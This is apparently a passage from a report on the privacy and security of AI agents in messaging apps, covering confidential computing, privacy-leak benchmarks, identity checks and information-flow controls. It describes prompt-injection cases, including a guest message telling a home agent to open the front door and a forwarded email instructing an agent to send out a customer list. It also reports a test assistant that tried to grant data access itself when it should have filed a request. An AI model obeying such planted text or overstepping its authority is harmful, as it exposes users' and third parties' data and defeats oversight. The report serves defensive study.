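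Maya also can't tell whether Tom wrote the reply she receives. By default, he has to approve each message and its recipients, but he can turn this off for a chat by choosing "Always allow sending to this chat". Reading messages requires a separate and much broader permission, Full Disk Access. Proton points out that a later version of ChatGPT could use that access for something else without macOS asking Tom again.

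Two reports differ on a known fault in the approval step. The Next Web reports that certain tasks can disable the approval prompt, which suggests that messages might go out unreviewed. iClarified reports that if a task already runs with approvals turned off, Messages may be unable to show the confirmation it needs before sending, so the message likely won't go out. iClarified's account is probably more accurate because it is more specific and includes OpenAI's workaround, which is to turn approvals back on.

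### Whittaker's argument

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, thinks agents threaten secure messaging as a whole. In *Signal's president warns AI agents are a threat to the internet's security* (Nolan, 2025), she says an agent would need access to a user's Signal contacts and messages to do its job. That access gives attackers a way in, and she says it "nullifies our reason for being".

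In an interview at Davos, Whittaker explained that an agent needs very broad permissions from the operating system because it has to take data from many apps (Bloomberg, 2026). The agent gathers that data in its context window, the text a model is working with at a given moment. An attacker who hijacks the agent doesn't have to break Signal's encryption, because the readable messages are already there, next to the user's contacts and card details. Whittaker calls this breaking the "blood-brain barrier" between the application and the operating system.

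Sataua's argument is strongest on who decides whether an agent can read messages. Signal's developers can encrypt messages well and collect very little data, but they can do little about a program that the operating system allows to read those messages. Apple is in a similar position with its own app, since the plugin uses existing macOS permissions and OpenAI didn't need Apple to build anything for it. She also reports that Lookout, which analysed more than 420 million mobile apps, found AI-related apps seeking increasing access over the past year.

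The plugin is a milder case than the one she fears. It has access only on Macs where someone has installed it, and it reads messages when the user asks. An agent built into the operating system could reach far more people, including many who never deliberately chose it. Malware and careless friends could read decrypted messages long before agents existed, but agents give ordinary users a reason to hand over the access themselves.

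Nolan reports some interest in translation and summaries, so Whittaker is less convincing when she says nobody wants AI in a messaging app. If nobody wanted these features, they would pose little threat.

### Local models and consent for each chat

The simplest reply to Whittaker is to run the model on the user's device. Maya's text would then stay on Tom's Mac, and no provider could store it or hand it over to a government. But the agent would still gather data from many apps in one place, so a planted instruction could still misdirect it. Models small enough to run on a laptop also tend to be worse at keeping information private, as the tests below show.

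Asking for consent in each chat would give the other participants a say. WhatsApp has a version of this called Advanced Chat Privacy. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), people can use it to stop messages in a sensitive chat from being used for AI features, such as mentioning Meta AI in the conversation. This is the only control discussed here that can protect Maya from Tom's choices as well as Tom from the provider's.

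But the setting only restricts software that respects it. An agent such as OpenClaw, which connects to WhatsApp as a linked device, receives messages just as Tom's phone would. WhatsApp could hide its own AI button in that chat, but presumably couldn't stop OpenClaw from passing the text to a model.

### Meta's Private Processing

Confidential computing is a more ambitious approach. It lets a large model run on a company's servers, but in principle the company can't read the data the model processes. Meta built Private Processing for WhatsApp features such as summaries of unread messages, and in May 2026 extended it to private conversations with Meta AI, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*.

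The system depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including its administrators. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that Meta last updated in October 2026, describes how a request travels:

1. The user's phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without saying whose.
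2. The phone connects through a relay run by another company, so Meta doesn't see the user's internet address.
3. The TEE sends a signed report of the hardware and software it is running. This is called attestation. The phone compares the report with a public log, which the internet company Cloudflare keeps, and refuses to connect if they don't match.
4. The phone encrypts the messages with a temporary key that only it and the chosen TEE hold.
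5. The model writes its summary, the TEE encrypts it for the phone, and the system loses access to the messages when the session ends.

The first two steps make it hard to target a particular person. If Meta can't tell whose request it is handling, a corrupt employee can't send one politician's messages to a machine they have tampered with. An attacker would have to compromise the whole system to be sure of reaching that politician. The public log also helps, because Meta couldn't install altered software without leaving a record that outsiders can check.

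Outside reviewers found serious problems before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), based on twelve weeks' work by the security firm Trail of Bits, lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. One high-severity issue was that attestation didn't guarantee freshness, so an old report could describe a machine that was no longer in that state. A medium-severity issue was that changing the encryption keys could reveal who users were. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy model. It also warns more broadly that anything the attestation leaves out can become a way for attackers to get in.

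Meta also hired NCC Group (2025) to assess the message-summary service. Two public, outside reviews are much better evidence than a company's promise. But Meta has since extended the system, so their findings may not apply to everything added later.

Some weaknesses are in the hardware. Meta acknowledges in its white paper that AMD, which makes the processors, excludes certain side-channel attacks from its guarantees. These attacks infer secrets from effects such as memory timing. The Nvidia H100 chips that run the models don't encrypt their own memory or the links between them. Meta argues that the packaging and speed of the hardware make interception difficult and that nobody sells equipment for tapping those links. These obstacles are probably enough to stop a curious technician, but a government with physical access to a data centre would be harder to stop.

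Private Processing addresses the complaint that Meta could read the messages. It addresses Whittaker's larger argument less well, because it handles requests from one app and keeps nothing afterwards. An agent that remembers last month's conversations and works across the user's email, calendar and chats has to store its data somewhere and act outside the TEE. Apple has a comparable system, Private Cloud Compute, for requests to its Siri AI that are too complex for the device. The Freedom of the Press Foundation recommended it in August, before its planned autumn release, as an alternative to the plugin.

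### Does the assistant repeat what it remembers?

Even if no provider sees the text, the agent can reveal it to the wrong people in an ordinary reply. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested this with assistants that speak for one person in a group chat. A colleague asks a reasonable question about work, and the assistant may give away something private in answering. Muses-Bench, described earlier, instead tested whether a model guards a secret from people who ask for it.

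The benchmark has 562 invented workplace conversations, set in teams of 20. The assistant has notes about its user, written like summaries of earlier talks with colleagues. The notes mix private facts with practical ones. One might record a chronic illness along with a wish to avoid extra work. If someone asks whether the user can take on another project, a good answer mentions the wish to avoid extra work but leaves out the illness.

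In a group of N recipients with K private facts, the assistant has to get N × K pairings of recipient and fact right. With 19 colleagues and five facts, that is 95 pairings, and getting one wrong is a leak.

Ruzzetti and colleagues gave each of seven models the same material twice, once with the reply visible only to the person who asked and once with it visible to the whole group. Both versions included a note that the user didn't want to share highly sensitive information with the recipients. GPT-5.5 leaked such information in 14% of one-to-one replies and 27% of group replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10% and 23%. Qwen3 14B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, went from 41% to 63%. Only Llama 3.1 8B leaked less often in the group, but the difference was slight, and it leaked in more than 60% of replies in both settings.

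They then tested the group setting without that note, and with two defences, a strict instruction to respect privacy and PrivacyChecker, which makes the model work through explicit steps about who should learn what before it answers. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of replies that leaked, and the second is the share that used at least one helpful fact from the notes.

| Model | No defence | Strict instruction | PrivacyChecker |
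| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% / 82% | 9% / 66% | 13% / 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% / 75% | 9% / 66% | 18% / 74% |
| Qwen3 14B | 65% / 81% | 51% / 77% | 31% / 75% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58% / 67% | 54% / 64% | 22% / 50% |

The strict instruction worked well on the two large models but made them noticeably less helpful. It worked only moderately well on the small ones, which still leaked in more than half of their replies. This is a problem for people who run a small model at home to protect their privacy, since their assistant may reveal to colleagues the data they kept from OpenAI. Ruzzetti and colleagues conclude that stronger defences make models substantially less useful. That seems too sweeping for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where PrivacyChecker more than halved the leaks while lowering usefulness by about one point.

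To find out why the models leaked, they were asked simpler questions about 200 of the conversations, such as who was present and who already knew the secret. The Llama models often lost track of the people in the chat. The large models mostly answered correctly, but many of their leaks came from misjudging what suited the whole group, or happened even though they had answered every question correctly. Better labels for who is in the chat would therefore probably help small models more than large ones. A rule that keeps a private memory out of the model's input when the wrong people are present, like the audience labels in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, would help both.

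The leak rates may be somewhat higher than in real life. The conversations are synthetic, another model judged the replies, and any disclosure of a private fact counted as a leak, even if the user might not have minded. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also no longer the newest models. But MuPPET covers only the user's own secrets, while Tom's assistant would also have access to Maya's. Tom has less reason to notice when it repeats those.

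### When the platform decides by rule

Messaging companies can also decide which AI services may access messages. In May 2025, along with the rate limits described earlier, Slack changed its terms to stop outside apps from copying messages in bulk, keeping long-term indexes of them, or using them to train language models. There is a good privacy case for this, because a copy on another company's servers doesn't disappear when someone deletes the original, and it may not reflect later changes in who is allowed to read a channel.

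But Slack's owner, Salesforce, sells AI search over the same messages. Companies that offer search across all of a customer's workplace apps relied on indexing those messages, and the new terms put their products at a disadvantage to Slack's own. The customer, whose staff wrote the messages, can't decide on its own to let a rival index them. The terms may protect both people's data and Salesforce's business.

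WhatsApp's rule is harder to defend on privacy grounds. In October 2025, Meta announced a ban on general-purpose chatbots in WhatsApp's business interface, which companies use to exchange messages with customers. The ban took effect on 15 January 2026. An airline could still use AI to answer questions about flights, but a company whose main product was an AI assistant could not offer it there. Meta said that such chatbots put a heavy load on a system it had built for other purposes. The chatbots had access only to what people chose to send them, not to their other conversations, so the ban did little to protect the privacy of anyone like Maya. It left Meta AI as the main assistant inside WhatsApp.

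In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban while it investigated. The European Commission opened a case that month, and in February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to impose temporary measures. Brazil's competition authority also opened a case. In March, Meta said it would let rival chatbots use the interface in Europe for a year, for a fee. The fee still favours Meta AI, which doesn't have to pay an outside company for access.

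Neither rule would stop an agent that uses the customer's own access. OpenClaw connects to WhatsApp as a linked device instead of through the business interface, and the Apple Messages plugin reads files on the user's disk. Apple has blocked unwelcome software before. Gurman cites Beeper Mini, which brought iMessage to Android phones until Apple shut it down. The Next Web doubts that Apple could block the plugin without changing how macOS grants access to the message database, a change that would also break legitimate software.

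If Apple closed that route, it would protect Maya's texts from OpenAI but also remove a competitor to Siri AI, which can search the same texts. A separate macOS permission for Messages would be easier to justify, provided it applied to every company's assistant. Apple already requires specific approval on the iPhone before ChatGPT can receive data from the Health app. A similar prompt on the Mac would at least let Tom share his messages without also giving access to his email, though Maya would still have no say in whether he shared her texts.

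## Is identity enough as the perimeter for agents?

An agent can pass every identity check and still send a company's data to a stranger. Supporters of using identity as the perimeter think most failures so far come from applying the principle badly, while critics think even perfect identity checks would miss the attacks that matter most. Many of the people in this debate work for companies that sell one of the remedies.

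### The case for identity

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on its cybersecurity blog, argues that early agents mostly repeat old mistakes. People share their passwords with agents, leave access keys in ordinary files and grant much more access than a task needs. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system that operates it. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that a separate identity keeps the agent's actions distinct from the user's in the logs. An administrator can also limit or revoke that identity without touching the user's account.

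Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, suggests a stricter version in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). When an agent works for one person, each request should carry that person's identity as well as the agent's. The agent can then do only what both it and the person are allowed to do, and the logs show both names. Anthropic announced a similar check for Claude Tag in June. Thakker would also let an agent propose changes to a company's systems but not apply them.

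Good identity practice also limits the damage from stolen credentials. NIST recommends short-lived tokens tied to a cryptographic key, so that a thief can't use a copied token without the key. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google Cloud already ties agents' identities to the environment they run in, which stops a thief from using stolen credentials elsewhere.

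Documented failures provide plenty of support for this side. OpenClaw's allowlist flaws came largely from trusting names that other people could adopt, and the tokens stolen from Drift gave broad access and worked from anywhere. Better identity checks would have prevented the first problem and greatly reduced the second.

### What a valid identity leaves open

*AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, argues that current methods authenticate only a container, such as a token or certificate, and not the model's instructions or what it is about to do. An agent can present a valid credential and exceed its mandate a moment later because a web page has changed its goals.

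*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may issue refunds up to a certain amount. A refund below the limit passes the access check, even if the company wanted a manager to approve it or had suspended refunds that week. This is only a moderate problem for identity-based security, since a company could add those conditions to its access rules. A refund prompted by a stranger's text is harder to catch, because the request still comes from an agent that is allowed to issue refunds.

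In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that controls a house and takes messages from guests. The owner asked the agent to read the guests' messages, and one message told it to ignore everything else and open the front door. SecAlign, a method of training models to resist planted instructions, did not reliably stop the attack. Checking the owner's identity would not have helped, because the owner was genuine and was entitled to open the door.

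Garg argues in *The Identity Chain* that the main risk is authorized access "used in unauthorized ways". He runs Aurva, which sells software that monitors what agents do with data. His main example comes from an unnamed executive, whose workplace assistant revealed salaries to an employee who had asked a harmless question about their team. The example is weaker than he suggests, because the employee had no right to see those salaries. Thakker's rule of checking both identities should have blocked the answer.

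Garg is more convincing about what happens when an agent works through another program. The agent calls a tool server, which queries a database using its own account, so the database's log no longer shows who made the original request. Identity checks at the start don't help much if later systems never receive the result.

Some identity vendors accept part of this criticism. *Agents Can Either Be Useful or Secure*, from the identity company Okta's subsidiary Auth0, calls identity the building block for safe agents but says that identity and broad permissions are no longer enough. Auth0 wants permissions to change with the task. It cites 10,000 simulated attacks as evidence that access to more services makes agents both more useful and easier to exploit, but doesn't describe how it ran the simulations.

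Both sides want agents to have their own identities, but they disagree about whether knowing who is making a request is enough to decide whether to allow it. The critics are right that it isn't, at least when the agent has read text from outside. The credentials belong to the agent and the person it works for, so they stay valid no matter who wrote that text.

### Permission for one task

Task-bound authorization gives an agent permission for a particular job and withdraws it afterwards. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a practitioner's account, describes why one team needed it. The team's test assistant was supposed to file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned a deadline and an absent colleague, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant access itself.

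The article then follows an invented employee, Emily, who asks an assistant for permission to view a customer's dashboard:

1. The software takes Emily's identity from her login and finds the dashboard's permanent identifier.
2. Ordinary code checks that she works with this customer and may ask for viewing access.
3. Emily sees exactly what the assistant will submit and confirms it.
4. The software records the assistant, Emily's account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, which is to submit a single request.
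5. The system that receives the request compares it with this record and accepts it once. The permission expires if nobody uses it.

If the software enforces these steps, the assistant can't ask for a different dashboard or grant the access itself. For riskier requests, the article recommends a confirmation the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint or a passkey (a login key stored on the user's device). Otherwise, an agent that controls the screen might press the approve button itself.

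This works well when someone can describe the task precisely. Many chat requests are more like "can you deal with this?" Ji and colleagues express the difficulty formally. Let T(q) be the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil a request q. An action a exceeds the agent's proper authority if

a ∉ T(q)

The set of actions a task requires, T(q), is usually not known in advance. If a language model infers it from a conversation that includes a stranger's text, the stranger can influence which actions seem necessary. Task-bound authorization therefore gives a strong guarantee about what the agent may do only if the task description comes from someone entitled to set it.

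The permission also has to cover details such as the recipient and the amount. *Five Primitives* notes that a network rule allowing an agent to reach a payment service doesn't limit which payments the agent makes. It also warns against putting the checks inside the agent's program, where one fault can disable both the agent's judgement and the checks.

### A record of who delegated what

A delegation record shows who gave an agent authority, what that authority covered and whether the agent passed any of it on. Suppose Ben asks an agent for a sales report, and the agent gets a second agent to draw the charts. A good record would show that the second agent was acting for the first, which was acting for Ben, and that Ben's request covered only reading sales figures.

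If every system checks the record, an agent can't pass on more authority than it received. Investigators can trace an action back to Ben, and an administrator can cancel the whole chain. This works only if each service preserves the record and refuses requests without one, and the tool servers Garg describes often don't.

Even a perfect record can't show what Ben intended. If he forwards a message that manipulates the agent into leaking data, the log will correctly show that the agent acted for Ben. Investigators could use the log to find the message, but only after the data had leaked.

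### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and who may see it. Much of the later work on agents builds on two systems from 2025, FIDES and CaMeL. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues built at Microsoft. Researchers at Google developed CaMeL.

FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. One marks it as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the other lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was. Only people who could read both pieces may read the result:

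{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

If the model reads an untrusted email, FIDES treats everything the model decides afterwards as untrusted. This would severely limit the agent in a busy chat, as the defence against worms would, so FIDES can hide the email from the model that makes the plan. It stores the text under a name, and the planning model can pass that name to a tool without reading the email.

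Suppose someone asks FIDES to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The planning model gives the stored emails to a second model that has no tools, then sends the colleague whatever that model returns. An instruction hidden in an email could still spoil the summary, but it couldn't change the recipient. If the plan depends on an email's contents, such as whether it asks for a meeting, the second model can return just "yes" or "no".

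CaMeL is stricter. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), it derives the whole plan from the user's trusted request, and the plan can't change in response to what the tools return.

In effect, these labels extend identity from accounts to text. Costa and colleagues mention that a label could even list everyone who might have contributed to a passage. The labels address the third of the four conditions, that the system taking the action can still trace which words came from whom.

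### A forwarded message

Suppose Ben works in sales, and his company's agent accepts his requests over Slack. He forwards a supplier's message and writes, "Can you deal with this?" The supplier's message contains a hidden instruction to email the customer list to an outside address. The model follows the instruction and tries to send the list.

| Check | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | Pass | Ben's account number is on the allowlist |
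| Agent's identity | Pass | The agent uses its own valid, short-lived credential |
| Permissions | Pass | Ben and the agent may both read the customer list and email outsiders |
| Delegation record | Pass | It correctly shows the agent acting for Ben |
| Flow rule | Block | Untrusted text influenced the decision, and the recipient may not read the list |

Kolluri and colleagues use a flow rule for tools that send data. Let c be the trust label on the decision to send, R the set of recipients and A(d) the set of people who may read the data d. The software allows the transfer only if

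c = T or R ⊆ A(d)

The agent read the supplier's message before deciding to send the list, so c = U. Only the company's sales staff may read the list, and the outside address isn't in that group. Both parts of the rule fail, so the software blocks the email without having to recognise the hidden text as an attack.

The result depends on labelling the forwarded text as untrusted even though it came from Ben's account. Costa and colleagues treat the user's own messages as trusted, which is reasonable when one person types to an assistant but risky in a chat full of forwarded and quoted text. An adapter can separate Ben's words from a forwarded message if the platform marks forwarded messages. If he copies and pastes the supplier's text, it will look like his own, so the decision will count as trusted and the list will be sent.

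A company could guard against this by requiring both parts of the rule, c = T and R ⊆ A(d), for customer data. The software would then block the transfer even if Ben had pasted the text. But he couldn't deliberately send the list to an outsider until someone added that person to its permitted readers.

### When the same rule blocks honest work

Now suppose the company has to recall a faulty product. Its delivery firm emails Ben to ask for the affected customers' addresses so it can collect the goods. Ben forwards the email and writes, "Please do what they ask."

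The agent has to read the email to find out what the firm wants, so its decision is untrusted. The delivery firm isn't among the customer list's permitted readers, so the flow rule blocks the transfer. The labels are the same as in the attack, so no rule that uses only those labels could allow one transfer and stop the other. Ben can tell the two transfers apart because he knows about the recall.

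He could name the recipient and the file himself, and the agent could then send the list without reading the email. That is safe, but he would be doing much of the work he wanted the agent to do. Costa and colleagues saw the same problem in simulated banking tasks, many of which required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file made the decision untrusted, so the software blocked the payment.

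PRUDENTIA, Kolluri and colleagues' successor to FIDES, can prompt the user either to approve one action or to endorse a piece of text so that the software treats it as trusted. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

Endorsement would be dangerous in Ben's case, because if he missed the hidden text in the supplier's message, the agent could follow the hidden instruction as a trusted one. Approving the single transfer is safer if the prompt shows him the recipient and the file. Kolluri and colleagues seem to have had a similar concern about secrets. PRUDENTIA can't declare confidential data public in one step and has to request approval for each transfer, because whether sharing is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

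### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. Without flow rules, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o. With flow rules, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES.

AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers rejected all three after inspecting them. They didn't count attacks that only altered text without redirecting the agent or leaking secrets, so a count of zero successful attacks doesn't mean the agent's answers were true.

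The cost was high. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed with no attack under way.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, no flow rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with flow rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with flow rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

In Slack, the setting most like a workplace chat agent's, FIDES completed about half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. Hiding text from the planning model helped a lot, since the ordinary agent completed only 20% of tasks under the same rules. Switching to a better model, OpenAI's o1, also raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

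Kolluri and colleagues, most of them also at Microsoft, think comparisons with an unprotected agent are unfair because real products usually ask a person before doing anything consequential. So they measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without asking anyone. Using o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3%. An agent with flow rules, which had to ask only when an action broke one, finished 35.5%. FIDES finished 50.1% and PRUDENTIA 59.1%.

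When the agents could ask for help, PRUDENTIA using o4-mini needed about 19 human decisions across the tasks it completed, compared with about 37 for FIDES. It finished slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% compared with 75.7% for FIDES, which seems worth it for about half the interruptions. But no real people took part, and the calculation assumes that users approve honest actions and reject malicious ones, when some people in an office would approve both.

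PRUDENTIA also blocked every attack in WASP, a test of agents that use simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. PRUDENTIA never needed human approval, and it completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. However, Ben's requests would be harder than the tasks in WASP, where users only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post. An agent can do either without reading anything a stranger has written.

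Ji and colleagues report an even better result for SEAgent, which labels tools, agents and databases and restricts the paths data may take between them. SEAgent stopped all the attacks they tried and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. But they measured security and usefulness on different benchmarks, so it is unclear how many of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks the same rules would block.

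Other successors extend the approach without settling its cost:

- *CaMeLoT* (2026) checks CaMeL's plan before any of it runs, for example to see whether untrusted data could determine a recipient. It leaves decisions about who may read the data until the plan is running.
- *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies CaMeL to several agents working together. It inherits a gap in CaMeL's tracking, which can label a value as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it.
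- *SPA* (2026) keeps the labels on anything an agent saves for later requests. This is useful in a chat, where an instruction could arrive on Monday and take effect on Friday.

The guarantees also depend on what a system assumes it can trust. FIDES and CaMeL trust the descriptions of an agent's tools, but *PACE* (2026) considers agents whose planning model also reads descriptions written by attackers. Third-party skills could easily expose a personal agent to such descriptions. Michael and Roesner add that FIDES and CaMeL apply one policy to every user, although PRUDENTIA lets users influence decisions as it runs.

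### Where the standards stand

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, the initiative promotes industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity. These aims are broad and don't settle how an agent should treat a message from Ben.

A separate NIST project on agent identity is more specific. It began that month with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The project continued in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), whose ten principles call for distinct agent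 identities, minimal and revocable access, and a record of actions that the agent can't alter.

NIST doesn't treat identity as sufficient. Biometric Update reports that, under the principles, stopping a confused deputy requires combining delegation, least privilege, a policy kept separate from the agent, and access decisions made by fixed rules. In Ben's company, that would put the decision about the customer list outside the language model. NIST acknowledges that current standards don't fully meet all ten principles, and it hasn't yet published its detailed guide to putting them into practice.

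In March, the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that people and agents expect finer control over access than most identity systems provide so far. Its work includes AuthZEN, a shared way for software to check with a policy service whether to allow an action. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is responsible for most of the other relevant specifications.

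| Specification | Status | What it would settle for an agent instructed by chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OAuth Token Exchange | IETF standard | How to record that the agent acted for Ben, and not as Ben |
| Rich Authorization Requests | IETF standard | How to ask for one action on one file instead of broad access |
| DPoP | IETF standard | How to stop a thief from using a copied token without the agent's key |
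| Transaction Tokens | IETF draft | How to carry Ben's identity and the limits of his request through later services |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | IETF draft | How the company's login system can control which apps the agent reaches for Ben |
| WIMSE | IETF drafts | How to identify the agent's program across different companies' systems |
| AuthZEN | OpenID Foundation specification | How the agent's tools can ask a policy service about each action |

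Rich Authorization Requests can describe a narrow permission, but the company still has to decide whether Ben should get it. None of these specifications defines a label for the author of a forwarded paragraph, so the transfer of the customer list could comply with all of them. AuthZEN could carry such a label to the policy service, but the agent's software would have to create it first.

These specifications also need a reliable link between the chat account and a person. A company can connect Ben's Slack account to his work login and use that identity in every later request. Someone who runs a personal agent from Telegram usually has no such login system. NIST considers consumer agents the harder case, partly because when a person shares their password with an agent, a service may be unable to tell the two apart. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on credentials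 that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is at an early stage.
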